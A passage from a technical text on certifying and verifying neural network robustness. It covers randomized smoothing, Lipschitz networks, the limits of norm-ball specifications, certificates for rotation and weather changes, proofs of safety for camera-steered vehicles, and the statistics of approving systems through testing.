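With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, p is only 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is about 1.9. If a million copies all got the same label, the radius would still be only 2.2. Certifying much larger radii therefore requires more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise.

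The formula comes from considering the worst possible base classifier. When an attacker moves the image, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. We know only that the base classifier gives the winning label to at least a share p of the original cloud. The winning label loses the most votes if the other answers lie where the moved cloud is densest relative to the original one, which is as far as possible in the direction of the move. These answers then fill a half-space whose flat edge is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the image. Once the image has moved that far, the edge cuts the cloud in half and the vote is tied. For every other base classifier with the same p, the winning label holds for at least this distance, and p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

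The half-space also appeared in the theorems about normally distributed data, as the set that grows least when expanded. Unlike those theorems, smoothing requires no assumption about the data's distribution, because the defender adds the noise and knows its distribution exactly.

The guarantee has two gaps. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so 10,000 certificates could include about ten false ones. An attacker can also move an image almost to the edge of its certified ball, where the vote is too close to settle with a limited number of copies. The classifier then abstains, which even a correct certificate permits, since it only rules out wrong answers.

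### Removing the noise first

Noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 127 grey levels. It moves a 224 by 224 image an ℓ2 distance of about 194, more than 100 times the radius it helps to certify. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifier on noisy images. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues later placed a diffusion model in front of an existing classifier to remove most of the noise in a single step. The diffusion model improves accuracy because it has learned what photographs look like. The certificate treats the two networks as one base classifier, so it remains valid even if the diffusion model makes mistakes.

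The denoised images still differ from the originals, and the difference grows with the noise. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) therefore search for noise that produces an image that misleads the classifier even after denoising, and train the classifier on these denoised images. They certified 64% of ImageNet images at radius 1, compared with 59% for Carlini and colleagues' method. They tested only 100 images, so the standard error of the 64% is about 5 percentage points.

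### Limiting how fast the output can change

A Lipschitz certificate finds a radius within which the label cannot change by dividing the classifier's margin by the most that margin can change per unit of distance. Suppose a two-class network outputs one score, whose sign determines the label. If the score is 0.3 and can change by at most 2 per unit of ℓ2 distance, no perturbation smaller than 0.15 can change the label.

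With more than two classes, the margin is the gap between the two highest scores. If the list of scores never moves further than the image does, the gap between any two scores can change by at most √2 times the distance the image moves. A gap of 0.2 therefore certifies a radius of 0.14.

A good limit on the slope is hard to find. The usual method multiplies the limits of the individual layers, but this can greatly overstate the slope of the whole network. For example, one layer might double its first input and halve its second, while the next does the opposite. Each layer has a limit of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged and the true limit is 1. For sixteen such pairs, the product would be over 4 billion and the true limit would still be 1.

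The product is much more accurate if each layer preserves lengths. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales networks of this type up to 2 billion weights. Their weight matrices are orthogonal, so they only rotate or reflect their input. An ordinary training step would break this orthogonality, so the method instead multiplies each matrix by a near-exact rotation and corrects the accumulated error after every pass through the data.

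The layers also need a nonlinear step that does not increase distances, so LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some of its numbers. It combines information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of its numbers one position. Hu and colleagues prove that shifts, with or without a change of sign, are the only convolutions of a single channel that preserve all distances.

A Lipschitz certificate takes one pass through the network and carries no risk of sampling error. It can still fail because of rounding errors, as Tobler and colleagues showed with a certifier of this kind.

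### Current certified accuracy

The table compares LipNeXt with the smoothed classifiers of Hedayatnia and colleagues. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each ImageNet radius.

| Test | ℓ2 radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Smoothing | 75.2% | 62.8% |
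| CIFAR-10 | 1 | Smoothing | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | Smoothing | 79% | 74% |
| ImageNet | 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | 1 | Smoothing | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet | 3 | Smoothing | 68% | 29% |

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt is much more accurate than smoothing on unaltered images, but smoothing certifies more images at radius 0.5 than LipNeXt does at the smaller radius of 0.42. On ImageNet, smoothing does much better on both measures. One likely reason is that smoothing can use powerful pretrained networks, while a Lipschitz network needs its own design and training.

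LipNeXt may improve with scale. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, although increasing its depth from 64 to 128 layers did not help. On CIFAR-10, the larger networks needed extra images from a diffusion model. Without those images, the best clean accuracy was 85.0% and the certified accuracy at radius 0.14 was 73.2%.

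### How large a radius of 1 is

On a 224 by 224 colour image, an ℓ2 change of 1, spread evenly, shifts each value by about 0.66 of a grey level. An attacker could instead change 100 values by 25 grey levels each, or take a single value from black to full brightness. Brightening the entire picture by one grey level is an ℓ2 change of 1.5, which is outside the certified ball of radius 1. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 change of 1, spread evenly, shifts each value by 4.6 grey levels.

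An ℓ2 certificate also covers an ℓ∞ ball whose radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √n, where n is the input dimension. The 64% that smoothing certifies on ImageNet at radius 1 therefore also holds for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.66 of a grey level. The usual ImageNet benchmark allows changes of 4 grey levels, and covering these with an ℓ2 certificate requires a radius of 6.1. With σ = 0.5, certifying that radius would require proving that the winning label's share of the vote is within 10^-33 of 1, which would take an infeasible number of votes.

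### Other kinds of noise

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might suit other norms. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) provides a general method for calculating certificates with different kinds of noise. However, two theorems from the same year show that the choice of distribution helps little for ℓ∞ changes.

In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) consider noise drawn independently for each input value, with standard deviation σ. If the base classifier depends only on the sum of all n values, the noise partly cancels, giving the sum a standard deviation of σ√n, but an attacker who adds ε to every value shifts the sum by εn. The shift relative to the noise therefore grows like √n, and the radius that smoothing can certify for every base classifier shrinks like 1/√n.

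If the winning label has 99% of the vote and one other label has the rest, the upper bound on the certified ℓ∞ radius is 7.1σ/√n. Gaussian noise achieves 2.3σ/√n, so other noise with the same variance could at most about triple the radius. For σ = 0.5 and n = 150,528, the bound is 2.3 grey levels, which is below the benchmark's 4. Uniform noise over a fixed range is worse because its radius shrinks like 1/n rather than 1/√n.

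Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, consider smoothing with any noise distribution, even one whose values depend on each other. If the certificate must work for every base classifier, the noise distribution must change very little under any shift the attacker can make. They prove that the noise variance then has to grow in proportion to n, the number of values in the image, for at least 99% of those values. They conclude that dividing the ℓ2 radius from Gaussian noise by √n gives almost the largest ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify.

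The theorem describes how the problem grows with dimension, but it does not rule out a noise distribution much better than normal noise at present image sizes. Suppose a lead of 50 percentage points in the vote should be enough to certify changes of up to 4 grey levels on a 224 by 224 image. Normal noise would need a typical size of about 9 times the full range of a value. The theorem's minimum is 0.3 times the full range, which current classifiers can handle.

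Neither theorem determines how much noise a classifier can tolerate, which depends on the images. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images remain recognisable under more noise. Suppose we enlarge a 56 by 56 image to 224 by 224 by repeating each pixel in a 4 by 4 block. Averaging each block then reduces the noise by a factor of 4, so the classifier can tolerate four times as much noise and the ℓ2 radius is four times as large. Since √n also quadruples, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Enlarging the images therefore does not by itself make certification harder, just as it did not change the robustness limit in the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues. However, real high-resolution photographs also contain fine detail, which averaging destroys even when the classifier needs it.

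### Choosing the noise for each image

The best noise level σ varies between images, so *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets σ depend on the image. The noise level must stay constant inside the certified ball, because the half-space argument compares two noise distributions of the same width. The method therefore uses one smoothed classifier to choose σ and certifies that the choice stays the same within some radius. A second smoothed classifier uses this σ to label the image. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their failure probabilities add up.

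The method is valid without any assumption about the data, but it helps only if different images suit different noise levels. On ImageNet, it covers a wider range of radii than one fixed level but does not beat the best fixed level for each radius. A standard smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 certified 52.4% of images at radius 1 and none at radius 2. With σ = 1, it certified 37.4% and 24.0% at those radii. Sun and colleagues' system certified 48.0% and 17.0%.

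Varying the noise does not overcome the √n barrier either. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 ball needs a radius of 1.74 to cover the standard ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, and the system certified 8.8% of images at radius 1.75. The best network with certified training in the previous section reached 35.5% on the same ℓ∞ ball. Smoothed classifiers trained for large radii may narrow this gap.

### Discarding some of the noisy copies

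Another idea is to count only the noisy copies that pass a filter, such as copies that the network classifies confidently or that resemble possible inputs. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that the usual formula can then give false certificates. If the filter discards nine of every ten copies and a label gets 90% of the remaining votes, it has the votes of only 9% of all copies, and the half-space argument applies to the 9%.

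In their simplest example, the input is a single number and σ is 1. The filter keeps noisy copies below −1, which vote for one label, and copies above 1, which vote for the other. An input of −0.1 gets 57.6% of the surviving votes for the first label, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the vote is tied at zero, only 0.1 away. Khilji and colleagues correct this by using each label's share of all copies, including the discarded ones. Here the two shares are 18.4% and 13.6%, and the corrected formula

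(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136))

gives exactly 0.1.

The usual formula remains valid if the filter keeps a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A filter that kept only realistic photographs would not be convex, because the point halfway between two photographs looks like a double exposure. For some non-convex filters, limiting how widely the copies that pass the filter can spread gives a larger radius than the corrected formula. These results require a fixed filter but no assumptions about how often each image occurs.

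### Certificates built from the training data

Pal and colleagues, whose theorems on localised data appeared earlier, also designed a classifier that uses the structure of the data directly. They assume that each class lies close to a low-dimensional flat subspace, and that the training images lie exactly on these subspaces.

One classifier approximates an input by a weighted sum of a few training images, then takes a majority vote among those images' labels. Finding the weights is equivalent to projecting a scaled copy of the input onto a many-sided solid whose faces correspond to sets of training images. All inputs that project onto the same face get the same label, and together they form a polyhedron that serves as the certified region.

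This region extends without limit in some directions, so it can include changes far larger than any that smoothing certifies. In a test on handwritten digits, with each image scaled to length 1, Pal and colleagues attacked a smoothed classifier using only changes inside their own polyhedra, which their method had already certified. At a distance of about 0.4, the smoothed classifier's accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing. Restricting the attack to these changes favours their method, because smoothing can also certify changes that fall outside the polyhedra.

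The label is constant throughout the polyhedron for any dataset, but justifying it as correct there requires the assumption about subspaces. Increasing the contribution of the selected training images never changes the label. This makes sense on a flat subspace, where the sum of two members of a class is another member, but the sum of two photographs of cats in different positions is usually not a photograph of a cat. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets may not have this structure and hope to extend the method to curved manifolds.

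### Cheaper certificates

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics processor. Hardware has improved since, but running the network tens of thousands of times per image is still too slow for a camera in a moving vehicle.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of randomized smoothing's passes through the network with a calculation. They treat the network's features as linear near the image, derive an approximate distribution for its output under noise, and sample from that distribution. The method was up to 494 times faster on small devices. They give a theoretical justification for the certificates, but drawing more samples cannot correct an error in the approximation.

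Weakening the guarantee also reduces computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes a proxy certificate that accepts an image if a score that takes little compute, such as the network's confidence on one noisy copy, is above a threshold. The threshold is set using separate calibration images so that, on average, an attacker can get at most 5% of future images accepted with a changed label.

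In a test on ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing used 2,000 passes per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. It certified 70.1% of labels, right or wrong. The proxy replaced the 1,950 certification passes with one and accepted 56.1% of labels, with an error rate of 2.3%. Including the passes that choose the label, it was 39 times faster. When ordinary smoothing also checked the images that the proxy rejected, the share of labels accepted or certified rose to 72.4%, but the combined process was only 2.4 times faster than smoothing alone.

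The saving is hard to extend to larger radii. In the simplest version, the threshold must keep the error rate on unattacked noisy images below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ),

where r is the radius. This is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14 but only about 0.013% for a radius of 1. Showing that the error rate is so low would take at least 7,500 calibration images, even if the proxy made no mistakes on any of them.

Unlike smoothing, the proxy also assumes that the calibration images come from the same distribution as the unattacked images in use, so a change of camera or season could invalidate the guarantee. Even if the distributions match, the 5% limit applies only to all images together, not to each class. If 1% of the images showed stop signs, the proxy could accept a wrong label for every one of them under attack and still meet the limit.

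## Stating what a perception system must do

"Recognise every pedestrian" is a sensible rule for a car, but a verifier cannot check it without a condition P on the network's input. A few inequalities were enough to state P for ACAS Xu, but the car's P would have to hold for every list of pixel values that shows a pedestrian and for no others.

Anyone who could write down P would already have a pedestrian detector, because they could evaluate P on each image from the camera. Bollig (2026) makes nearly the same point in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, writing that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog, we would probably not need a neural network any more. We might still need one if P were correct but too slow to evaluate in a moving car. The network would then be a fast approximation of P, much as the ACAS Xu networks approximate their original table. But nobody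 has even a slow definition of this kind for pedestrians.

The rule also concerns the street, and pixels do not fully determine what is there. At night, a street with a pedestrian in dark clothes and the same street without one may produce identical images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of a network that must recognise a car 5 metres ahead. The image depends on that distance, the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road, and no formula covers all of these.

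### What a norm ball leaves out

In place of the inputs that a network will meet in use, researchers usually specify small regions around known images, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, explain. For images x₁, …, x_N with labels y₁, …, y_N, the requirement becomes

f(x) = yᵢ for every x with ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

This contains only numbers and labels, so a verifier can use it. It doesn't need a definition of a pedestrian because people have already labelled the N images.

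We cannot demand the same stability around every possible image. A series of changes, each smaller than ε, can turn a picture of a pedestrian into a picture of an empty road. If none of these changes may alter the label, both pictures must get the same label, so only a classifier that always gives the same answer meets this requirement. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a weaker requirement that lets the label change where the network is close to a decision boundary.

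Norm balls around listed images leave gaps, partly because they rarely contain future images. A photograph taken from the same car a second later will almost always differ from every listed image by more than ε in some pixel.

Second, many harmless changes are large. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can turn black into white along every sharp edge, a change far outside the usual ℓ∞ ball.

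Third, a small change can alter the correct label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, by Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), shows two changes to a photograph of a tennis ball and a strawberry. One is nearly invisible and has an ℓ2 size of 24.3, while the other removes the tennis ball and has a size of only 23.2. Any ℓ2 radius large enough to include the harmless change also includes the removal of the tennis ball. Present ImageNet certificates reach radii of about 3, so this particular conflict does not yet arise in practice.

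A measure of distance good enough to solve the problem would be hard to construct. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with another label. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance and one labelled image of each class, we could classify any new image correctly by giving it the label of the closest labelled image.

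Their definition is stricter than a specification needs to be. For example, a specification could give each image its own radius within which the correct label is certain to stay the same. But that radius would still exclude every harmless change larger than the smallest change that alters the correct label.

### Classifiers that ignore real changes

A classifier that always answers "3" withstands every attack on a picture of a 3, but it still answers "3" when someone turns the 3 into a 5. Jacobsen and colleagues call the altered picture an invariance-based adversarial example, because the classifier's answer stays the same even though the correct label has changed. Such a picture is an adversarial example under the error-region definition but not under the other two given earlier.

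They demonstrated both kinds of error on the concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Their classifier measures the length of only the first 490 coordinates and compares it with a threshold between the two radii. It is right on nearly all random points, but an attacker can exploit the ten coordinates that it ignores:

- From the outer sphere, the attacker shrinks the first 490 coordinates until their length is below the threshold, then enlarges the other ten until the total length is 1.3 again. The point is still on the outer sphere, but the classifier now assigns it to the inner one. For a typical point, the distance moved is about 0.5.
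- From the inner sphere, the attacker leaves the first 490 coordinates alone and enlarges the other ten until the total length is 1.3. The point is now on the outer sphere, but the classifier still assigns it to the inner one. The distance moved is about 0.7.

Neither attack works from the other sphere. Someone who started from the inner sphere and looked only for changed answers would therefore find no errors, and might wrongly conclude that the classifier handles that sphere well.

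Jacobsen and colleagues then tried to change what people see in handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, they looked for a training digit of another class that would lie close to it after a small rotation, shift or change of size. They altered the test digit to resemble this neighbour. One version changed about 26 of the 784 pixels by any amount. The other changed every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. A panel of 40 people judged that the first version changed the digit in 55% of cases and the second in 21%.

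On the digits that the first version changed, an undefended network agreed with people 54% of the time, and a network designed to withstand changes to a few pixels agreed 38% of the time. This suggests that the defence made the network less sensitive to real changes, but the difference is only about nine pictures. The second version gives no such evidence, because the undefended network was wrong on all the digits that version changed.

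Tramèr and colleagues found a clearer failure at a radius of 0.4, where they attacked a network with a certified accuracy of 87%. They altered some pictures automatically and others by hand. People saw a different digit in 37% of the automatic pictures and 88% of the handmade ones, and the network agreed with people on 60% and 12% respectively. For each set, the two percentages add up to nearly 100%, as expected if the network almost always kept the original label. The certificates were therefore valid, but they guaranteed that the network would keep the original label even when the alteration had made it wrong.

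A radius of 0.4 is extreme, since at 0.5 an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey square. Tramèr and colleagues used handwritten digits because no other image task had networks that could withstand such large changes. The labelling study by Bartoldson and colleagues showed that some attacked CIFAR-10 images also no longer fit their original label, even at the standard radius.

A simple defence can cause this insensitivity. Rounding every pixel to black or white before classification removes most small changes, but it also removes a grey stroke that turns a 1 into a 4. A smaller radius reduces the problem, although Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to confuse than others, so one radius may not suit all images. Tramèr and colleagues also blame datasets in which a crude feature predicts the label, and suggest adding more varied training images.

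### Whether small changes match real attackers

The norm ball also implies a particular attacker, who receives an image and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubt that many such attackers exist. They argue that most papers on defences study abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern, and they distinguish five sets of rules for an attacker:

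- **Indistinguishable change:** The attacker starts from a given input, and nobody may be able to notice the change.
- **Content-preserving change:** The attacker may change a given input visibly but must keep its content. For example, people who stream a pay-per-view boxing match illegally crop it or film a television screen to evade automatic detection. Their viewers do not mind, as long as they can follow the fight.
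- **Non-suspicious input:** The attacker may create any input that seems genuine, such as a television advertisement that secretly gives commands to a voice assistant.
- **Content-constrained input:** The attacker may create any input that serves a purpose, such as malware that still works.
- **Unconstrained input:** The attacker may create anything.

Norm balls are meant to represent the first set of rules, but most of the examples follow the other sets. Gilmer and colleagues call their examples sketches and admit that the voice assistant example works only if the device does not confirm the command aloud. They ask anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one realistic example of an attacker bound by those rules.

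The usual defence of norm balls is that they provide a minimal test. If an invisible change can alter a network's answer, the network fails any reasonable specification, whoever the attacker is. Jacobsen and colleagues, despite their criticism, call robustness to such changes a useful benchmark task. This defence holds only if the radius is small enough to preserve the correct label, and it makes passing the test necessary but not sufficient for meeting a specification.

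The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about how much a result matters for security. A network that passes the test still has little protection against an attacker with stickers or a printer. Failing may also matter little if attackers cannot set the camera's pixel values directly, although it shows that the network misclassifies some images very close to ordinary ones.

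### Attacks on commercial traffic-sign systems

Tests on real cars show how much the rest of the system matters. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes printed speed-limit signs that consistently fooled one commercial system under real driving conditions. The team designed the signs without access to the system's inner workings. The paper calls this the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

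*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the first large-scale measurement of such attacks across commercial systems. Some published attacks succeeded 100% of the time against certain functions but did not carry over to others, so overall success was much lower than earlier academic work had suggested. A possible major reason is what the study calls spatial memorisation, a feature common in today's commercial systems.

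Memory could make it harder for an attack to hide a sign and easier for one to make a false sign appear. Suppose a car photographs a sign 40 times as it approaches, and the system remembers any sign that it recognises once. If the pictures were independent, an attack with a 95% chance of hiding the sign in each picture would hide it in all 40 only 13% of the time. An attack with a 5% chance of making a false sign appear in each picture would succeed at least once 87% of the time. Pictures of the same sign are not independent, so the actual figures would differ.

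Robust accuracy on single images does not determine how often a car misses a sign. The 2024 study uses new measures of success that account for the system's memory. A specification would also have to describe the whole approach to the sign, including what the system remembers.

### Rotations and scaling

Some harmless changes to an image have simple formulas, so a specification can include them even when they are large. For example, P can contain every image obtained by rotating a given photograph by up to 10 degrees. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, a method for certifying robustness to rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing.

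As the angle φ increases, each pixel of the rotated picture takes its value from a different place in the original, so its value follows a curve. A verifier works best with straight lines, so DeepG encloses each curve between two of them. It finds the lower line as follows:

1. Calculate the pixel's value at several angles. In one example, the values at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
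2. Find the highest line that is nowhere above these points, in the sense of having the smallest average gap. Here it is 1.07 − 0.90φ.
3. Calculate a limit on how far the curve could fall below the line between the points. Here the limit, including a safety margin, is 0.10.
4. Lower the line by this amount. The curve now stays above 0.97 − 0.90φ at every angle in the range.

DeepG finds the upper line the same way and passes both lines to a verifier. For CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 10 degrees in either direction, DeepG certified 87.8% of the images the network had classified correctly. An older method, which calculates a separate range for each pixel, certified 28.4%. For handwritten digits shifted by up to 2 pixels in each direction, DeepG certified 77% and the older method certified 0%.

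Larger networks took much longer. One with 312,000 units averaged nearly nine minutes per image, even for rotations of only 2 degrees.

These certificates still apply only to listed photographs. They also depend on someone choosing a range of angles that preserves the label, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Moving a camera around a pedestrian reveals parts of the scene that rotating a flat picture cannot.

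### Weather and other changes without a formula

Fog and rain have no simple formula in terms of pixels, so Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, use an image generator to define them. Their system, GCert, represents a change as movement in one direction through the generator's input space. If z is the input that produces the original picture and v is the direction, P contains the images

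G(z + tv), for every t from 0 to a chosen maximum.

The inputs form a straight line segment, which a ReLU network maps to a chain of straight segments. A verifier can trace these segments exactly, with much less computation than a region with many dimensions would require. Extra training makes the images change gradually along the line.

For weather, the generator learns from separate collections of pictures, such as sunny and rainy scenes. It also receives a number that sets the strength of the effect. Yuan and colleagues tested whether a driving network kept its steering decision on 500 road pictures:

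| Weather effect | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.5 | Strength 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 97.5% certified | 80.3% certified | 70.9% certified |
| Fog | 96.2% certified | 75.2% certified | 61.7% certified |

Where certification failed, the network may really have changed its decision, or the verifier's bounds may have been too loose.

A strength of 0.8 has no physical unit, so these results guarantee nothing about, for instance, fog with a visibility of 50 metres. The method also adds fog to each photograph in only one way, while real fog may be thicker on one side of the road. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that GCert cannot certify changes that were not in the generator's training data. They recommend retraining the generator on any that worry users.

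GCert still starts from particular photographs. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) removes this restriction. Parameshwaran and Wang train one network to compress images from a driving simulator into a few numbers and another, the decoder, to turn these numbers back into images. They divide the space of compressed images into regions according to the driver's action, such as turning left. They then join the decoder to the driving network and check that every point in the "left" region leads to a left turn.

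This specification covers infinitely many images, and people can understand what it means. But its rule for when to turn left comes from the recorded actions in the same dataset used to train the driving network. If those actions were wrong for some kind of bend, the proof could confirm that the network repeats the mistake. The check also applies to one image at a time, so it doesn't show where the car ends up.

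### Steering an aircraft by camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, follow the consequences of each steering decision over time. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz who led the work on Reluplex.) They studied a Cessna 208B taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second in a flight simulator. A network receives images from a camera on the right wing and estimates two quantities: the distance p from the centre line, in metres, and the heading error θ, in degrees. The steering angle, also in degrees, is

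φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

An aircraft 5 metres to one side and pointing straight ahead therefore steers 3.7 degrees back towards the centre. In each time step Δt, its position and heading change according to

p ← p + vΔt sin θ and θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ,

where v is the speed and L, the distance between the front and back wheels, is 5 metres.

Both safety requirements are easy to state in terms of p and θ. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centre line, and it must move towards the centre. But the network receives an image instead of p and θ.

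Katz and colleagues therefore trained a generator on 10,000 simulated greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels, each labelled with its p and θ. They placed the generator in front of the steering network, as in the taxiing benchmark from VNN-COMP, so the combined network has four inputs: p, θ and two numbers for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible.

The proof then has four steps:

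1. Divide all combinations of p from −11 to 11 metres and θ from −30 to 30 degrees into a grid of 128 by 128 cells. Each of the 16,384 cells is about 17 centimetres wide and half a degree high.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause.
3. Put these angles into the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach in the next time step.
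4. Follow these transitions to see whether the aircraft could leave the runway.

For the last step, let F(c) be 1 if the aircraft might leave the runway after starting in cell c, and 0 otherwise. F is 1 for all cells more than 10 metres from the centre line. For every other cell,

F(c) = the largest F(c′) among the cells c′ that can follow c.

A program applies this rule repeatedly until no value changes. Cells that still have F = 0 are proven safe. The other cells are undecided, because the method rounds every possible movement up to whole cells and may include movements that never happen.

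The proof succeeded for every starting position on the runway if the heading error was reasonably small. The undecided cells on the runway were near its edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards. The aircraft probably has too little time to turn in those cases.

Katz and colleagues also started with all positions on the runway and heading errors of up to 10 degrees, and calculated where the aircraft could be at each later time. Within 16 seconds, the set of possible states had shrunk to a small region near the centre line, and it did not grow again.

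### Where the proof depends on the generator

This proof covers a whole journey, which no certificate for single photographs can do. It holds even if the generator's two extra numbers change arbitrarily from one moment to the next. But it applies only to images that the generator can produce, and those depend on several choices the researchers made.

The two extra numbers originally ranged from −1 to 1. After a first round of verification, Katz and colleagues noticed that values near the limits often produced unrealistic images, so they reduced the range to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removed 36% of the possible combinations. The decision may well be right, since a camera would not produce those images. But it relies on the researchers' judgement and a comparison with the training images, and the verifier could not check it.

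A poor generator can also make the proof easier. One version the group trained produced only views between the dashes of the centre line. A verifier would have had fewer kinds of image to check, and a successful proof would have looked the same as one based on a better generator.

To choose between generators, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator could produce for the same p and θ. The distances were smaller for the generator they chose but not zero, so the proof does not strictly cover even all of the training images. Adding a norm ball around every generated image could extend the proof, and they suggest combining the two kinds of variation in future work. Someone would still have to show that every future image lies inside one of these balls.

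The training images come from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and the group leaves other weather and times of day to future work. The proof also does not cover deliberate interference. The researchers who trained the steering network had already found sequences of image noise that could make a network steer the aircraft off the runway. This does not contradict the proof, because the generator does not produce such noise.

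### Tighter analysis and an emergency brake

Later work has improved the calculation more than the description of the images. Cai and colleagues reduced the rounding by analysing two time steps together. In their version of the taxiing problem, this left 240 cells that the aircraft might still occupy, compared with 661 under the older method.

They also studied a car that must brake for a stopped vehicle, dividing distance and speed into a grid of 100 by 100 cells. In simulations, 3,463 of the 10,000 cells led to collisions, which left 6,537 that might be safe. Analysing one time step at a time did not prove any of these safe, even when the car was 60 metres away and barely moving.

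A cell is 60 centimetres wide, but a slow car moves a centimetre or two in each 0.05-second time step. The method rounds this movement up to a whole cell every time, so in the analysis the car drifts forward until it hits the obstacle. Analysing three steps together proved 2,669 cells safe.

Letting the network update the brakes 5 times a second instead of 20 made the controller much easier to verify, reducing the share of undecided cells from 38.7% to 3.5%. It also made the controller slightly worse, increasing the number of cells with collisions by 4.4%.

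The generator in this study has four extra numbers to represent variation in the surroundings, but Cai and colleagues let each vary only between −0.01 and 0.01, so the images for a given distance probably differ very little. They say the method must be improved further to handle wider ranges and sharper images, and that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

Much stronger automated provers could settle the undecided cells and handle wider ranges, sharper images and larger generators. But proving that the car brakes safely on a real road would still require someone to state which images its camera can produce there, and finding that out requires observation as well as deduction.

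## Evidence for approving a system before deployment

Most evidence for approving a system comes from testing it on samples of the inputs it is expected to receive. The best possible result is a long run of trials without a failure.

### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose that a system fails each trial with the same probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that it passes N trials without a failure is (1 − p)^N. For 95% confidence, we rule out every p that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives the largest p that remains:

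p ≈ ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N.

One failure in N trials raises this limit to 4.7/N, and two raise it to 6.3/N. For the network that made no errors on 20 million random points from the concentric spheres, the limit is about one error in 6.7 million.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Even a car ten times as safe as human drivers would have a 26% chance of a fatal crash within that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

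Aviation sets much lower limits. Engineers give each part of an aircraft an assurance level based on the worst result its failure could have. The table shows the usual limit for large aircraft and the failure-free flight time needed to demonstrate it.

| Level | Worst result of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion (342,000 years) |
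| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,420 years) |
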